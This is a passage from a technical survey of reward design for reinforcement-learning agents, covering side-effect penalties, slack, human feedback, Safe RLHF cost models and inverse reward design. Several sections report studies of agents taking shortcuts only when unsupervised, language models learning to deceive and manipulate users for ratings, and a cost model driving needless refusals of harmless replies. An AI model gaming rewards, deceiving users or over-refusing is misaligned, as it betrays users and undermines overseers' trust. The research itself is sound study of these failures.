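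Çağatan and Zhao found that training opened a gap between an agent's observed and hidden rewards, and that using a larger model did not close it. In one of their worlds, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden reward but is penalized in the observed reward only while a supervisor is present. Before training, models of all sizes did badly on both rewards. After training, the observed reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden one in the successful runs at 7 billion parameters and also at 14 billion, although the larger agent did better on both rewards. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped early for lack of money, so their final gap might differ.

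*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9 percent of runs, compared with 0.6 percent for a sibling model with different later training.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Like the driving teams that Knox and colleagues asked, most designers respond to bad behaviour by adjusting the reward and retraining until the agent behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

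An agent's behaviour depends on the algorithm and the length of training as well as on the reward. Suppose the parcel robot has a penalty of 3 for breaking a vase and, early in training, has discovered only the long route. It doesn't break the vase, so the designer keeps the penalty. With more training, it finds the short route and starts breaking vases. A different algorithm might find the short route sooner. Knox and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch between tuning and final training is common, because designers typically train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning.

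Booth and colleagues measured the effect in a small world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed the discount or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average total of about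 139,000 well-fed steps with one algorithm and about 15,000 with another.

Next, the researchers gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and the algorithm's settings. The participants tried about four rewards each. The researchers then computed the best policy for each final reward, so poor training could not explain any bad behavior.

- 83 percent of the rewards led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53 percent therefore failed to describe the task.
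- Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. With at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than the one they submitted.

Eighty-three percent of the participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the points over a run, and this caused many of the errors. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the scores seems sensible. The agent collects 0.3 points on most steps there, but loses a point per step if it walks back from the food hungry and thirsty.

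Ninety-seven percent of the participants also added guidance that the algorithms didn't need, such as points for not being thirsty. In a moon-landing game described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants likewise preferred rewards that give points throughout the run.

Booth and colleagues studied only one toy world, and most of their participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams. But those teams work on tasks where nobody can compute the best policy, which makes a bad reward harder to notice.

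Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune extra rewards that guide learning, as long as these stay separate from the reward that defines the task. A designer may also correct the task reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something about what people want. Raising the vase penalty is reasonable if the owners turn out to value the vase more than the designer thought. It is a mistake if the edited run already scores higher and the robot still bumps into the vase because it is only half-trained. To catch overfitting, the designer can keep some buildings out of the tuning process and repeat the final test there with a second algorithm and a longer training run.

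### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent keeps causing a listed harm | Penalty too small, or poor training | Edit the harm out of the run. If the written return falls, the penalty is too small for what people want; if it rises, training is at fault |
| The agent does nothing | Penalty too large, or the agent gave up before it became competent | Script a competent run. If it scores less than idling, the reward is at fault |
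| The agent ends its runs early | Ending is worth too much, or the agent never found the goal | Compare the written return of an early ending with that of reaching the goal |
| Recorded harm falls but complaints continue | The penalty measures the wrong thing, or the harm has moved somewhere unlisted | Record the harm directly, then look for new damage along the agent's new route |
| The written return rises while an outside measure falls | Wrong reward, or a faulty outside measure | Show people runs from before and after the fall, with data on anything a camera would miss |
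| The agent behaves well in the tuning buildings but not in new ones | Reward wrong for the new buildings, or the agent learned a misleading cue | Edit a run from a new building. If the harmless version scores higher, suspect the cue |
| Behaviour changes with the algorithm or the length of training | Reward tuned to one set-up, or one agent is poorly trained | Score both agents under the written reward. If the one that does more harm scores higher, the reward is at fault |
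| A larger agent suddenly behaves differently | It found a loophole, or a better way to do the task | Compare the small and large agents on measures kept out of the reward |

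## Learning the penalty from human feedback

Once a robot is in use, it can learn missing penalties from the reactions of the people around it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed a way to do this in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and described it fully in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

Their method has five steps:

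1. Solve the task. The agent finds the policy with the highest average task return, J*, ignoring side effects.
2. Set the slack, δ, which is the number of task points the agent may give up to avoid side effects.
3. Collect feedback about which actions cause side effects, and in which states.
4. Generalise. A statistical model predicts the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, using features such as the type of floor and whether the robot is pushing a box.
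5. Solve the task again, this time choosing the policy π that solves

minimise N(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ J* − δ

Here N(π) is the total predicted penalty and J_R(π) is the average task return. If several policies tie on N, the agent takes the one with the highest task return.

This arrangement is called lexicographic because the agent handles its objectives in a fixed order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. The penalty stays separate from the task reward, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay a dirty rug equals. The slack is in the same units as the task, and the task reward that the designer tested stays unchanged.

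The method is for harms that people dislike but can tolerate for a while. Each harm must happen every time the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, and it must be visible immediately. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that the order of the objectives may have to change for safety-critical harms.

### Slack and the parcel robot

Suppose the parcel robot has learned that people mind broken vases. The short route past the vase still earns 15 task points, and the harmless long route earns 11.

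| Slack | Long route open | Long route locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Short route, vase broken | Short route, vase broken |
| 4 | Long route | Short route, vase broken |
| 15 | Long route | Robot stays in its dock |

With a slack of 3, the robot must earn a return of at least 12, which rules out the long route, so it breaks the vase however large the learned penalty is. With a slack of 4, it takes the long route however small the penalty is. A slack of 15 allows it to give up the whole delivery, so it falls back into the inaction trap when the door is locked.

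Any slack from 4 up to just under 15 works in both buildings, which is almost the same range that worked for the penalty weight λ. For a single harm, both numbers set the most the robot will give up to spare the vase. With several harms, each can have its own λ, but one slack covers the entire run, and the robot will use all of it to spare even an empty paper cup if somebody once objected to damaging one.

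Saisubramanian and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects. The agent solves the task, removes every action that causes a side effect, and solves it again. The slack it needs is the drop in return, here 15 − 11 = 4. If removing those actions makes the task impossible, as it does behind the locked door, the calculation gives no finite answer and a person has to choose the slack.

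A user may also want to overrule the calculation when it returns a finite slack. In one of their examples, giving up half of the task's value removes every side effect, while giving up a quarter leaves a penalty of 3. The calculation returns half, although many users would accept the penalty of 3 to give up only a quarter. They suggest showing the user what the agent would do at several levels of slack, which seems right because routes are easier to choose between than numbers.

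### Forms of feedback

People can tell a robot about side effects in several ways, and the robot can also find out for itself.

| Form of feedback | What it reveals | Bias or drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of randomly chosen actions | Which actions do harm, all over the building | Hard to judge an action out of context; a plain yes or no hides severity |
| Approval of the agent's own actions | Whether its present route does harm | Reveals nothing about the alternatives |
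| Corrections | A better action at the point where the agent went wrong | The agent treats every other action there as harmful; somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | One complete acceptable run | The agent treats every difference from its own policy as a harm; places off the route stay unknown |
| Exploration without a human | The penalty for each action the agent tries | Mostly covers places near the usual route; can do real damage |

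A robot that learns from human approval of its own actions can still avoid the vase by going through the garden, as it did under the vase penalty, because it has no feedback about the garden. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports this problem in simulation. An agent that only avoided the disapproved actions did about as much harm as one with no feedback, because the actions it took instead were often as bad or worse. Generalising the feedback to similar states reduced the harm.

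Demonstrations can cause the opposite error, where the robot learns to penalize harmless actions. For example, if a resident shows the robot the long route and happens to keep to the left of the hall, the robot may learn that walking on the right does harm.

### What the feedback experiments found

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these forms on two simulated tasks, both on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, an agent pushed a box over surfaces it could dirty, with a penalty of 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe. In the second, a car could splash through puddles at speed, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were near and 5 otherwise. They did not test approval of the agent's own actions, but they did test an idealised form in which the agent learned the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions.

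Corrections needed the fewest examples. Strict approval of random actions, which rejects anything harmful, cut side effects substantially with 500 queries, as did exact penalties. Lenient approval, which rejects only severe harm, did worse because the agent never learned about mild side effects. Demonstrations didn't always help, even when there were more of them, but they were better than no feedback. Exploration worked within a reasonable number of runs because the agent spent most of its time exploring the area around its usual route, which was the only area it needed to know about.

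The ranking of the forms of feedback changed when every route did some harm. Strict approval then became much less useful, because the agent had to choose the least harmful route but could not distinguish mild harm from severe harm. Demonstrations now did about as well as the other forms.

All of this depended on the agent being able to represent the cause of the harm. When the researchers removed the surface type from the box-pushing agent's inputs, the feedback became contradictory because the same push was acceptable in one place and not in another, and the agent learned less well. More feedback doesn't solve this problem, since a robot that can't detect rugs can't learn to avoid them.

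The feedback in these tests also contained no mistakes, and the largest budget was 7,000 queries. At ten seconds per query, a person would need more than 19 hours to answer them all, and nearly an hour and a half to answer 500. Saisubramanian and colleagues list slow and inaccurate human answers among the problems they have yet to solve.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) tried to reduce this effort by letting the user mark a bad stretch of behaviour and explain what was wrong with it. A program then generated thousands of similar stretches for learning the penalty. A simulated user had to mark about 3 stretches in a small grid world and 4 in a stock-ordering task, but 123 in highway driving, where there are many ways to change lanes too often. The researchers still set the weight on the learned penalty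 by hand, and in the grid world, doubling the best weight slowed learning.

### Harms that depend on earlier actions

People may forgive a car that splashes them once but object if it does so all the way down the street. The harm then depends on the whole run, so a penalty on a single action can't describe it properly. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with a small memory for such cases. The memory moves between a few conditions, called nodes, as events occur, such as driving fast through a puddle. At the end of the run, it classifies the side effect as none, mild or severe.

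The agent learns this memory from runs that people have labelled. It then looks for the best policy that keeps each class of harm below a set frequency and loses no more than the slack. In the box-pushing task, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild harm and dirtying more counted as severe. A memory of eight nodes, trained on 75 runs, classified 91 percent of new runs correctly. In the driving task, a memory of seven nodes, trained on 300 runs, classified 89 percent correctly.

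| Side effects over 10,000 simulated runs | Box pushing, slack 20% | Driving, slack 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 95% severe, 2% mild | 100% severe |
| Earlier method, perfect knowledge of single-action harms | 95% severe, 3% mild | 99% severe |
| Memory of eight or seven nodes | None | None |

With a slack of 15 percent, the box-pushing agent found no acceptable policy. The clean results are a little easier to get than they look, because the researchers set the permitted frequency to zero. The agent could meet that limit by wrapping the box or slowing down at every puddle, without keeping count. People still have to supply the list of events that the memory responds to.

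The earlier method failed for another reason as well, which matters to anyone who wants to use slack. Its algorithm doesn't let the agent spend the slack where it likes, but allows only a small share at each decision:

slack per decision = (1 − γ) × δ

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Srivastava and colleagues built a tiny example in which wrapping the box costs 5 and the slack is 5. With γ = 0.99, the agent may lose only 0.05 at any one decision, so it never wraps the box, even with perfect knowledge of the harm. The parcel robot would have the same trouble. With γ = 0.95, a slack of 4 becomes 0.2 per decision, and the robot has to give up its four points all at once, at the junction where the routes part. The table of routes above therefore holds only for an algorithm that applies the slack to the whole run, as the one by Srivastava and colleagues does. It remains unclear why the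 earlier method did so much better in its own tests.

### Choosing what to ask, and how

Since people have limited patience, an agent should ask where an answer would teach it most, in a form that people are willing to use. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the states into groups with similar features and send more questions to the groups where recent answers contradicted the agent's predictions. For each round, the agent picks the form of feedback f with the highest value of

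ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the chance that the person will answer in form f, and C(f) is the effort the person needs to do so. V(f) is the gap that remained between the answers and the agent's predictions after the agent last learned from that form. Anand and Saisubramanian call V information gain, but the formula favours forms with a small V. The last term favours forms the agent has rarely received, where t is the number of rounds so far, n(f) is how often the agent has received form f, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

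The agent could choose among several forms of feedback, which were approval, corrections, demonstrations, comparisons of two actions, and the direction of a person's gaze. It could also choose versions of approval and corrections in which the person stated how severe the side effect was. In four simulated tasks, the penalties it learned led to no more harm than those learned with rival ways of choosing questions. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in a room full of vases.

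The average cost of finishing the task, mostly a count of steps, shows what this caution took away from the work.

| | Navigation | Vases | Box pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Adaptive questions | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of harms | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't affect the task substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the agent taking 75 percent longer in the vase environment. Much of that extra time is needed to avoid harm, since even an agent with perfect knowledge took 51 percent longer. But the method has no slack to limit how much task performance the agent can lose. It adds the learned penalty to the task reward with a weight of 1, so the designer is again setting by hand how much side effects count relative to the task.

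The tests were also easy in that the navigation and vase tasks each had only three combinations of the relevant features, such as a vase on carpet or a vase on a hard floor. Once the agent had asked about each combination, it had little left to learn. A program simulated the answers, and the agent had the correct values of ψ and C from the start.

Real people may not understand what a robot is asking. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot explained what it was unsure about before 12 participants gave demonstrations. When it reported that it was unsure about "distance to the laptop", some participants moved its arm closer than they had without the explanation, to show a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as they could.

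### Learned penalties for language models

Developers of language models also use penalties learned from people. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asks people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model learns a reward for helpfulness, another learns a cost for harmfulness, and training uses the Lagrangian method to keep the average cost below a limit. Separate questions also seem easier to answer. Annotators agreed 69.0 percent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 percent about safety, but only 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

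The cost model learns mainly from comparisons. If c(a) and c(b) are the costs of two replies, the model's probability that people will find a more harmful is

σ(c(a) − c(b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference counts, so comparisons can't establish where "safe" ends. For that, *Safe RLHF* adds labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons swamp the labels, because k replies have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 pairs. They construct a case with five replies in which a safe reply ends up on the unsafe side merely because others are safer still.

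They then used both kinds of cost model to classify 1,000 replies from a model trained with *Safe RLHF*, and human experts checked the ones classified as safe. The *Safe RLHF* cost model passed only 94, of which 86 were safe. A cost model that Pandit and colleagues trained on plain safe-or-unsafe labels passed 786, of which 714 were safe. The older model had therefore rejected at least 628 harmless replies. It appeared to react to words such as "dangerous", even in a reply advising the user not to do something. A penalty like this makes a language model more likely to refuse, just as an excessive λ keeps the parcel robot in its dock.

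The older cost model did just as badly on an outside benchmark of 450 prompts, many of them harmless but alarmingly worded. Pandit and colleagues had a smaller advantage in other results. People judged their language model less harmful than *Safe RLHF*'s in about 59 percent of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues also went back to a fixed penalty weight, which they chose by trying several values.

Other successors keep the learned cost but change the limit on it or the questions people are asked. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses human judgments of whether a response is harmless in absolute terms, as well as which of two responses is more harmless.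 The absolute judgments directly address the missing boundary between harmless and harmful responses.

### What people fail to report

A learned penalty can cover only harms that somebody noticed. The resident who corrects the robot may never visit the garden, and whoever slips on the wet floor may not know that a robot knocked the sign over. *RLHS* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in chatbots that give advice, where a reply can please the user now and turn out badly later. Its evaluators see a simulation of what would follow before they give feedback, which improved the trained models' shopping, restaurant and course advice. This method suits delayed harms better than unsuspected ones, because a simulation can't include a harm it has no way of representing.

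People also report harms that don't exist. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback reflects people's beliefs about how the world works, and that standard methods can mistake a false belief for a preference. Suppose a resident wrongly thinks the robot's wheels scratch the tiles and stops it whenever it enters the hall. The robot infers that the resident minds having it in the hall, and keeps avoiding the hall even after the resident finds out that the tiles are fine.

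Even when people's reports are accurate, someone still has to choose the size of each penalty. When people only approve or correct actions, Saisubramanian and colleagues give every disapproved action the largest penalty in the problem. When people say "mild" or "severe", someone has to turn those words into numbers, such as 5 and 10. With those values, an agent will cause one severe harm to avoid three mild ones, but if severe were 20, it would cause the three mild harms instead. The slack means these penalties don't have to be weighed against the task reward, but they are still weighed against each other.

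An agent can also do harm while it is learning. Timely corrections and questions about imagined actions can prevent this, but exploration in a real building risks it. Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend using a simulator where exploration is risky, but concede that a designer must then specify the penalties in the simulator. Those penalties can go wrong in the same ways as other hand-set penalties.

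### Exploiting a learned penalty

An agent trained on a learned score will look for ways to raise it, and people's reactions are no safer a measure than a formula. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* found that language models trained on simulated users' ratings reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get good ratings. It reports the same problem even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable.

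In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) measured how a learned reward becomes less reliable during training. They trained a language model with reward models for counselling and story writing, and tested it on outside benchmarks. The learned reward kept rising, but the counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

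Their remedy automates the designer's list of penalties. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent replies, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and may write one new penalty. A third model checks every reply against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5, higher than the best scores reached with the learned reward alone. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not stop the exploitation.

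This is good evidence that a penalty needs revising while the agent trains. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because many of the 20 penalties for counselling concerned repetitive habits that do little harm in any single instance. The 0.5 weight is also set by hand, and the list omits any harm that the second model fails to identify.

### Changing the environment instead

Where the robot can't learn, or can't do its task without harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest leaving the robot alone and changing its surroundings. They call this environment shaping. The user watches some runs, estimates the harm, and picks the change that maximises

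reduction in harm − cost of the change

If the robot can no longer do its task within the slack, the user undoes the change and tries another.

For the parcel robot, the obvious change is to put the vase on a shelf. The robot can then keep its short route and earn 15 points per delivery, compared with 11 for the detour. If moving the vase takes effort worth 20 points, the 4-point gain makes up for it after five deliveries. Moving the vase also works when the long route is locked, a case in which no amount of feedback could have saved it.

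In the box-pushing simulation, the simulated user could choose from 24 changes to the environment, such as covering the rug or moving a vase into a corner. After watching at most five runs, it found one that prevented all side effects without altering the agent's route. Learning from feedback did not achieve this, but the comparison favored changing the environment, because the agent's description of the world left out the rug and the agent was allowed no slack in performing its task.

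Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 responses for each of two products. About 74 percent would use a protective sheet if a household robot splashed the wall, and 92.5 percent would fit a pothole sensor to a self-driving car. Of those willing, more than 60 percent would pay for it themselves, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. These are survey answers, and people may be less willing when they actually have to pay. A manufacturer could also use shaping to pass the cost of a poor reward on to its customers.

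Shaping still only works if someone notices the harm and is allowed to move things. Pedestrians splashed by a car, for example, can't fill in the puddles. A permanent change can also get in the way of other tasks or machines, such as a new shelf that blocks a cleaning robot. And the robot learns nothing from the change, so it will break the next vase someone leaves in its path. To address this last problem, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that the robot treat a person's corrective rearrangement of the scene as evidence about its reward.

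## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant

Human feedback can teach a robot about a harm only after somebody has noticed it. A robot can sometimes avoid an unlisted harm earlier by considering how its reward was designed. A designer who tests a robot on lawns and dirt paths chooses penalties that work there. If the robot later reaches some other terrain, the lack of a penalty is no evidence that the terrain is safe, because the designer never had to think about it.

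*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. A designer has a true reward in mind and looks for a written reward that produces good behaviour. The agent infers which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write the reward it received. In the paper's example, a robot built for grass and dirt comes across lava.

### The probability model

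Let φ be the list of a route's features, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the route's return is the weighted sum w·φ. The written weights are w̃, the true weights are w\*, and M is the environment the designer had in mind. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in M that scores well under the true reward:

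P(w̃ | w\*, M) = exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes the robot takes in M when it follows w̃. The number β stands for the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at a very high β the designer almost always picks the best one. Z(w\*) is the sum of the numerator over every reward the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

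Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) × P(w\*)

P(w\*) is the prior, the candidate's probability before the agent sees the written reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the designer's map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. The designer chooses between a reward that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and writes the first. Suppose also that β = 1 and that there are two candidates for the intended reward, which differ only in how they score lava.

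| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points per square of dirt, grass, lava | −1, −3, 0 | −1, −3, −50 |
| Prior | 95% | 5% |
| True return, dirt route | −4 | −4 |
| True return, grass route | −6 | −6 |
| Chance that the designer writes the "dirt" reward | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability afterwards | 95% | 5% |

The chance is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) for both candidates, so the written reward doesn't separate them. It does provide information about grass. If a candidate gave grass only −1, the chance of the designer writing the "dirt" reward would be 0.12, so that candidate's probability would fall by a factor of about seven relative to A and B. The agent becomes fairly sure about grass, but its uncertainty about lava doesn't change.

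Z is hard to compute for a real task because it requires working out the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the agent as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour the written reward produces, and applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

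### The lava experiments

Experiments tested the method on random grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The experiments compared agents that took the written reward literally with agents that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously, using the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

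In the simplest version, the robot had a detector for each terrain, including lava, and the researchers drew the written weights at random. The cautious agents reliably avoided the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor gave the same reading for lava as for the target, and the other gave the same reading for lava as for grass. A literal agent could head for the lava if its reward relied on the first sensor, while a cautious agent went to the target that both sensors identified.

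The hardest version had no lava detector. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers turned these values into a written reward in two ways. When they fitted a linear formula to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples, the cautious agents did about as well as in the simple version. Every method did worse when they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava square as the target.

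These results come from one artificial world, and the researchers chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on similar tasks. The results support the idea that an agent can recognise terrain its designer didn't consider, at least when that terrain produces unusual sensor readings.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Suppose a new map offers a shortcut over two squares of lava or a detour over six squares of dirt. The shortcut returns 0 under candidate A and −100 under B. If B has a 5 percent probability, the shortcut returns −5 on average and the detour returns −6, so an agent that maximises its average return crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over candidates is the same as planning with the average weights, so the agent's uncertainty doesn't change what it does.

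They therefore have the agent draw a sample of candidates and choose the route whose worst return within the sample is highest:

best route = the ξ that maximises min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

If the sample includes B, the shortcut's worst return is −100 and the robot takes the detour. But 20 draws miss B about 36 percent of the time, and 100 draws less than 1 percent. Small samples cause more trouble when there are several unfamiliar terrains, because a single sampled candidate must penalise all of them. The researchers got safer behaviour by taking the minimum separately at each step, which let different candidates penalise different terrains.

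The robot's behaviour also depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. If standing still scores zero under every candidate reward, a robot that is unsure about its surroundings stays still. The best results came from setting the zero at the average features of the training routes, which makes the robot favour routes like those it would have taken in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this worked because their test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best choice to vary between tasks.

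*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) also plans for the worst reward consistent with an expert's demonstrations. It proves that an agent can find such a plan in polynomial time whenever it can solve the ordinary planning problem in polynomial time.

### When caution becomes refusal

A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one.

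How much the robot gives up by planning for the worst case depends on the prior. Suppose the parcel robot's candidate reward functions allow any unfamiliar object on a route to be worth anything from −L to L points. With the correct vase penalty of 6, the short route returns 9 and the long route 11. If the long route crosses something new, its worst return is 11 − L, so for any L above 2 the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. That is the right choice if the new object is a garden that should carry a penalty of 8. If it is a doormat that can be crossed harmlessly, the robot has broken the vase needlessly. If both routes contain something new, the robot stays in its dock for any L above 11, because the worst return on either route is then negative.

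L therefore works like a penalty weight on everything unfamiliar, and the designer sets it by hand through the prior.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that if the range of possible rewards is wide enough and the agent can't learn which is true, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. For example, if a prize is in one of two boxes and the agent may open only one, choosing by coin toss wins half the prize on average, and any other rule does worse when the prize is in the box it is less likely to open. Caution can limit the damage from not knowing the reward, but the agent needs more information to do well.

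### Asking about rewards

The designer is an obvious source of that information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a program that buys flights. She adjusts the weights on price and number of stops until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a test set. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight in testing, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

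Inverse reward design would leave the program uncertain whether Alice dislikes overnight flights, since her reward shows only which flight she likes best in the test set. Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask her to choose between two rewards, both of which ignore stops. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

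In their tests, as few as five small questions like this led to better decisions in new settings than ordinary inverse reward design. The answers came from a simulated designer whose error rate the program already had. The method also needs the feature to be present in the training environment. Alice could compare overnight flights with others because the test set contained them, but comparing routes on a map without lava reveals nothing about lava.

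### Asking about features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids weights. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the unsure ones alone until the user gives permission. Choosing a few useful questions is difficult, but necessary because users don't want to be asked about every object.

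The agent first discards features that could never matter. In one example, a robot has to switch something off in another room. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and other paths involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door. No best plan would touch the third box or the other door, whatever the user allowed. The robot finds the relevant features by planning as if everything unknown were allowed, noting what that plan changes, then forbidding those changes and planning again. Here it finds four relevant features, and a shortcut lets it skip checking 11 of the 16 combinations.

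If the robot may ask about only k features, it picks the question with the smallest possible regret. Regret is the return it misses by not asking the best other question. Suppose a parcel robot may ask about one feature, and can earn 15 points by crossing a rug, 11 by crossing a lawn, or 5 by a route that changes nothing.

| Question | Worst case | Return after asking | Return after the other question | Regret |
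| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May I cross the rug? | Only the lawn is allowed | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| May I cross the lawn? | Only the rug is allowed | 5 | 15 | 10 |

A robot that doesn't know whether the user wants a carpet kept clean should ask. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm for choosing questions in 1,500 simulated six-by-six offices, each with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. It found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, choosing questions at random worked almost as well.

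If this robot asks poor questions, it works more slowly but does no more harm, because it still changes nothing without permission. However, until someone answers, it protects a rug that may not matter as strictly as a valuable vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that the agent stops if it can't do its task without a side effect the user forbids. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent starts with no safe plan and asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

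### Keeping options open until the designer decides

Sometimes the designer can't answer yet. Turner and colleagues derived the earlier formula for an impact penalty, λ = p/(1 − p), from a game in which the designer reveals the true reward only after a delay. At each step the designer reveals it with probability p, so the average wait is 1/p steps. After that the agent maximises the true reward, so the problem is how it should act until then.

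They prove that the agent should act as though its reward in each state s were

(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

with future rewards discounted by (1 − p)γ per step, where γ is the ordinary discount. R̄(s) is the average reward in that state over all the candidates. V̄(s) is the average, over the same candidates, of the best return the agent could earn from there if it had just learned the true reward. The first term favours doing what is probably wanted, and the second favours staying able to do whatever turns out to be wanted.

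Suppose that breaking a vase saves 4 points now, and there is an even chance that the designer will turn out to want the vase, in which case an intact one will be worth 10 points. Keeping it is worth 5 points on average, but only once the designer decides. If the discount factor is γ = 0.99 and the chance of a decision at each step is p = 0.1, discounting for the wait reduces the 5 points to about 4.5, so the agent spares the vase. If p = 0.01, discounting reduces them to about 2.5, so the agent breaks it.

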